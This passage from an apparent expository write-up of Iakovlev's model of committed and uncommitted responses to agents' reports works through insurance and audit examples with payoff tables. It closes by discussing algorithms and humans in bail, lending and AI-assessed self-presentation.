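where $u_\theta$ is the preferred utility and $b_\theta$ is 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. These functions are bell-shaped, with convex tails, so lotteries can help the company. Each also includes a quadratic term that is never more than 0.02.

The company could ask whether the applicant is a high risk. If he answered honestly, the company's uncommitted responses would give him 0.1 after "yes" and about 0.67 after "no", a spread of 0.57. If it instead asked whether he is a low risk, honest answers would get him 0.9 after "yes" and about 0.26 after "no", a spread of 0.64. Answering the second question honestly is the only polarizing strategy.

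The best plan gives the applicant a utility of about 0.3 whether he answers "yes" or "no". If he says "no", he gets this utility for sure. If he says "yes", he has a 43% chance of a premium worth about 0.7 to him and otherwise gets the highest premium, which is worth 0.

In a variant of the example, the company's payoff from a low-risk applicant is $0.5-(1-u)^2$, which is concave, so a lottery no longer helps when the company is certain that the applicant is low-risk. A link state now appears, because medium-risk applicants say "yes" 15.5% of the time. The response to "no" falls because that message now comes from a riskier group, while the response to "yes" hardly changes. If more medium-risk applicants said "yes", the company would switch to a distinctly higher premium after that answer, and the spread would fall.

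The best plan in the variant sets a sure premium after "yes" and a lottery after "no". Iakovlev reports the following figures for the two examples.

| | No communication | Best guarantee | Best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's payoff, original | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Applicant's utility, original | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Company's payoff, variant | 0.238 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Applicant's utility, variant | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.61 |

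In the original example, the guarantee is about 10% higher than the payoff without communication, and the best equilibrium is about 30% higher. In the variant, the guarantee improves on asking nothing by less than 1%. (The company's payoffs match the functions without the small quadratic terms. Including these terms raises all three original payoffs by about 0.015 and leaves the comparison much the same.)

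The small terms are needed to make honesty the only polarizing strategy in the original example. Without them, the company's response to "no" would stay the same even if many low-risk applicants gave that answer. The small terms make the response change, but only slightly. If the company sets the gap in its committed plan 0.3% too small, there is an equilibrium in which about 80% of low-risk applicants say "no". The best plan would then give the company less than it could get by asking nothing.

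### Why two states close the gap and three usually do not

Iakovlev (Proposition 3) shows that with two states, the best guarantee equals the best equilibrium payoff, $V^*=\overline V$, if the polarizing strategy is unique. That strategy is then full revelation, so each message corresponds to one state and the formulas for $V^*$ and $\overline V$ coincide.

Uniqueness is essential. The audit company with quadratic losses had it and could approach its best equilibrium payoff, but the company with linear payoffs lacked it and could guarantee no more than it would get by asking nothing.

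With three states, a principal who uses a two-message mechanism cannot tell some of them apart. She could use a separate message for each state, but Iakovlev's Lemma 3 shows why this may not help. A bank has low standards with probability 0.5, and middling or high standards with probability 0.25 each. The audit company's payoff from a score $a$ is $1-a$ if standards are low and $a$ if they are high. If standards are middling, its payoff is highest at some intermediate score.

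Suppose a mechanism has an equilibrium in which the bank reveals its standards completely, and name each message after the type that sends it. The same mechanism then has this less informative equilibrium:

| Bank's standards | Says "low" | Says "middling" | Says "high" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Middling | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| High | 0% | 100% | 0% |

After "middling", the company thinks all three types are equally likely. The payoffs from low and high standards then add up to the same total for every score, since $(1-a)+a=1$, so the company gives the score that is best for middling standards. After "low", it is certain that standards are low. Its uncommitted responses to both messages are therefore the same as under full revelation, and the bank is still indifferent between the two messages. The bank has no reason to say "high" either, because an uncommitted company would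 now respond to that unused message with the worst score.

The committed plan can't remove this equilibrium without also removing full revelation, because the bank's incentives to send "low" and "middling" are the same in both equilibria. The company's plan therefore has to work reasonably well even when the reports barely separate the types. The plan that achieves $\overline V$ generally relies on a different lottery for each type and doesn't meet this requirement.

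Iakovlev's proof relies on the linear payoffs, which make the two extreme types cancel exactly, but other payoffs create similar equilibria. Take the earlier example with three equally likely states, 0, 0.4 and 1, in which the principal's best action is the expected state. Starting from full revelation, let the agent say "middle" 60% of the time in state 0 and 40% of the time in state 1. The expected state after "middle" is still

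$$\frac{0.6\cdot 0+1\cdot 0.4+0.4\cdot 1}{0.6+1+0.4}=0.4,$$

and the other two messages still reveal their states. All three responses are unchanged, so any mechanism that supports full revelation also supports this strategy. With three states, it takes two numbers to describe a belief, but the action is a single number, so many different beliefs lead to the same action.

### When an algorithm decides most cases

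Iakovlev interprets $\chi$ as the share of cases that an algorithm decides, and concludes that some human decisions are essential but that their share can be as small as the designer likes. Iakovlev suggests applications to lending, insurance and bail, and argues that comparing the accuracy of algorithms and people on their own leaves out how each affects what applicants reveal.

The model requires that the algorithm and the human decide separate cases and that the applicant not know which of them will decide his. In US bail cases, however, the algorithm gives advice and a judge makes every final decision (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026, *Man and Machine*). In the first randomized field trial, judges followed the recommendations 70% of the time, and their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges without the tool. The algorithms also rely on recorded facts such as age,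 charges and criminal history, which a defendant can't choose the way Iakovlev's agent chooses a message. Even where people decide some cases alone, they may imitate the algorithm instead of drawing their own conclusions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of such automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis.

People do present themselves differently depending on who decides. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, found that participants described themselves as most analytical when only an AI would assess them and least analytical when only a human would. Their self-descriptions fell in between when an AI handled the early stages and a human made the final decision. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, found that workers who knew an AI would evaluate their output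 produced more of it, but at lower quality for a given quantity. These results show that assessment changes behavior, but not that a small chance of a human decision makes reports more informative. Goergen and colleagues attribute their effect to a belief that AI values analytical traits, whereas Iakovlev's agent balances a known rule against what a human would infer.

The model also assumes that the agent's preferences are the same in every state and that the principal knows them exactly. Barton (2024), in *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences*, found that when a sender's preferences vary slightly and privately, persuasion is generically impossible in settings where earlier work had found persuasive equilibria. Iakovlev's mechanisms rely on the same kind of exact indifference as those equilibria, but real applicants differ in how they feel about risk.
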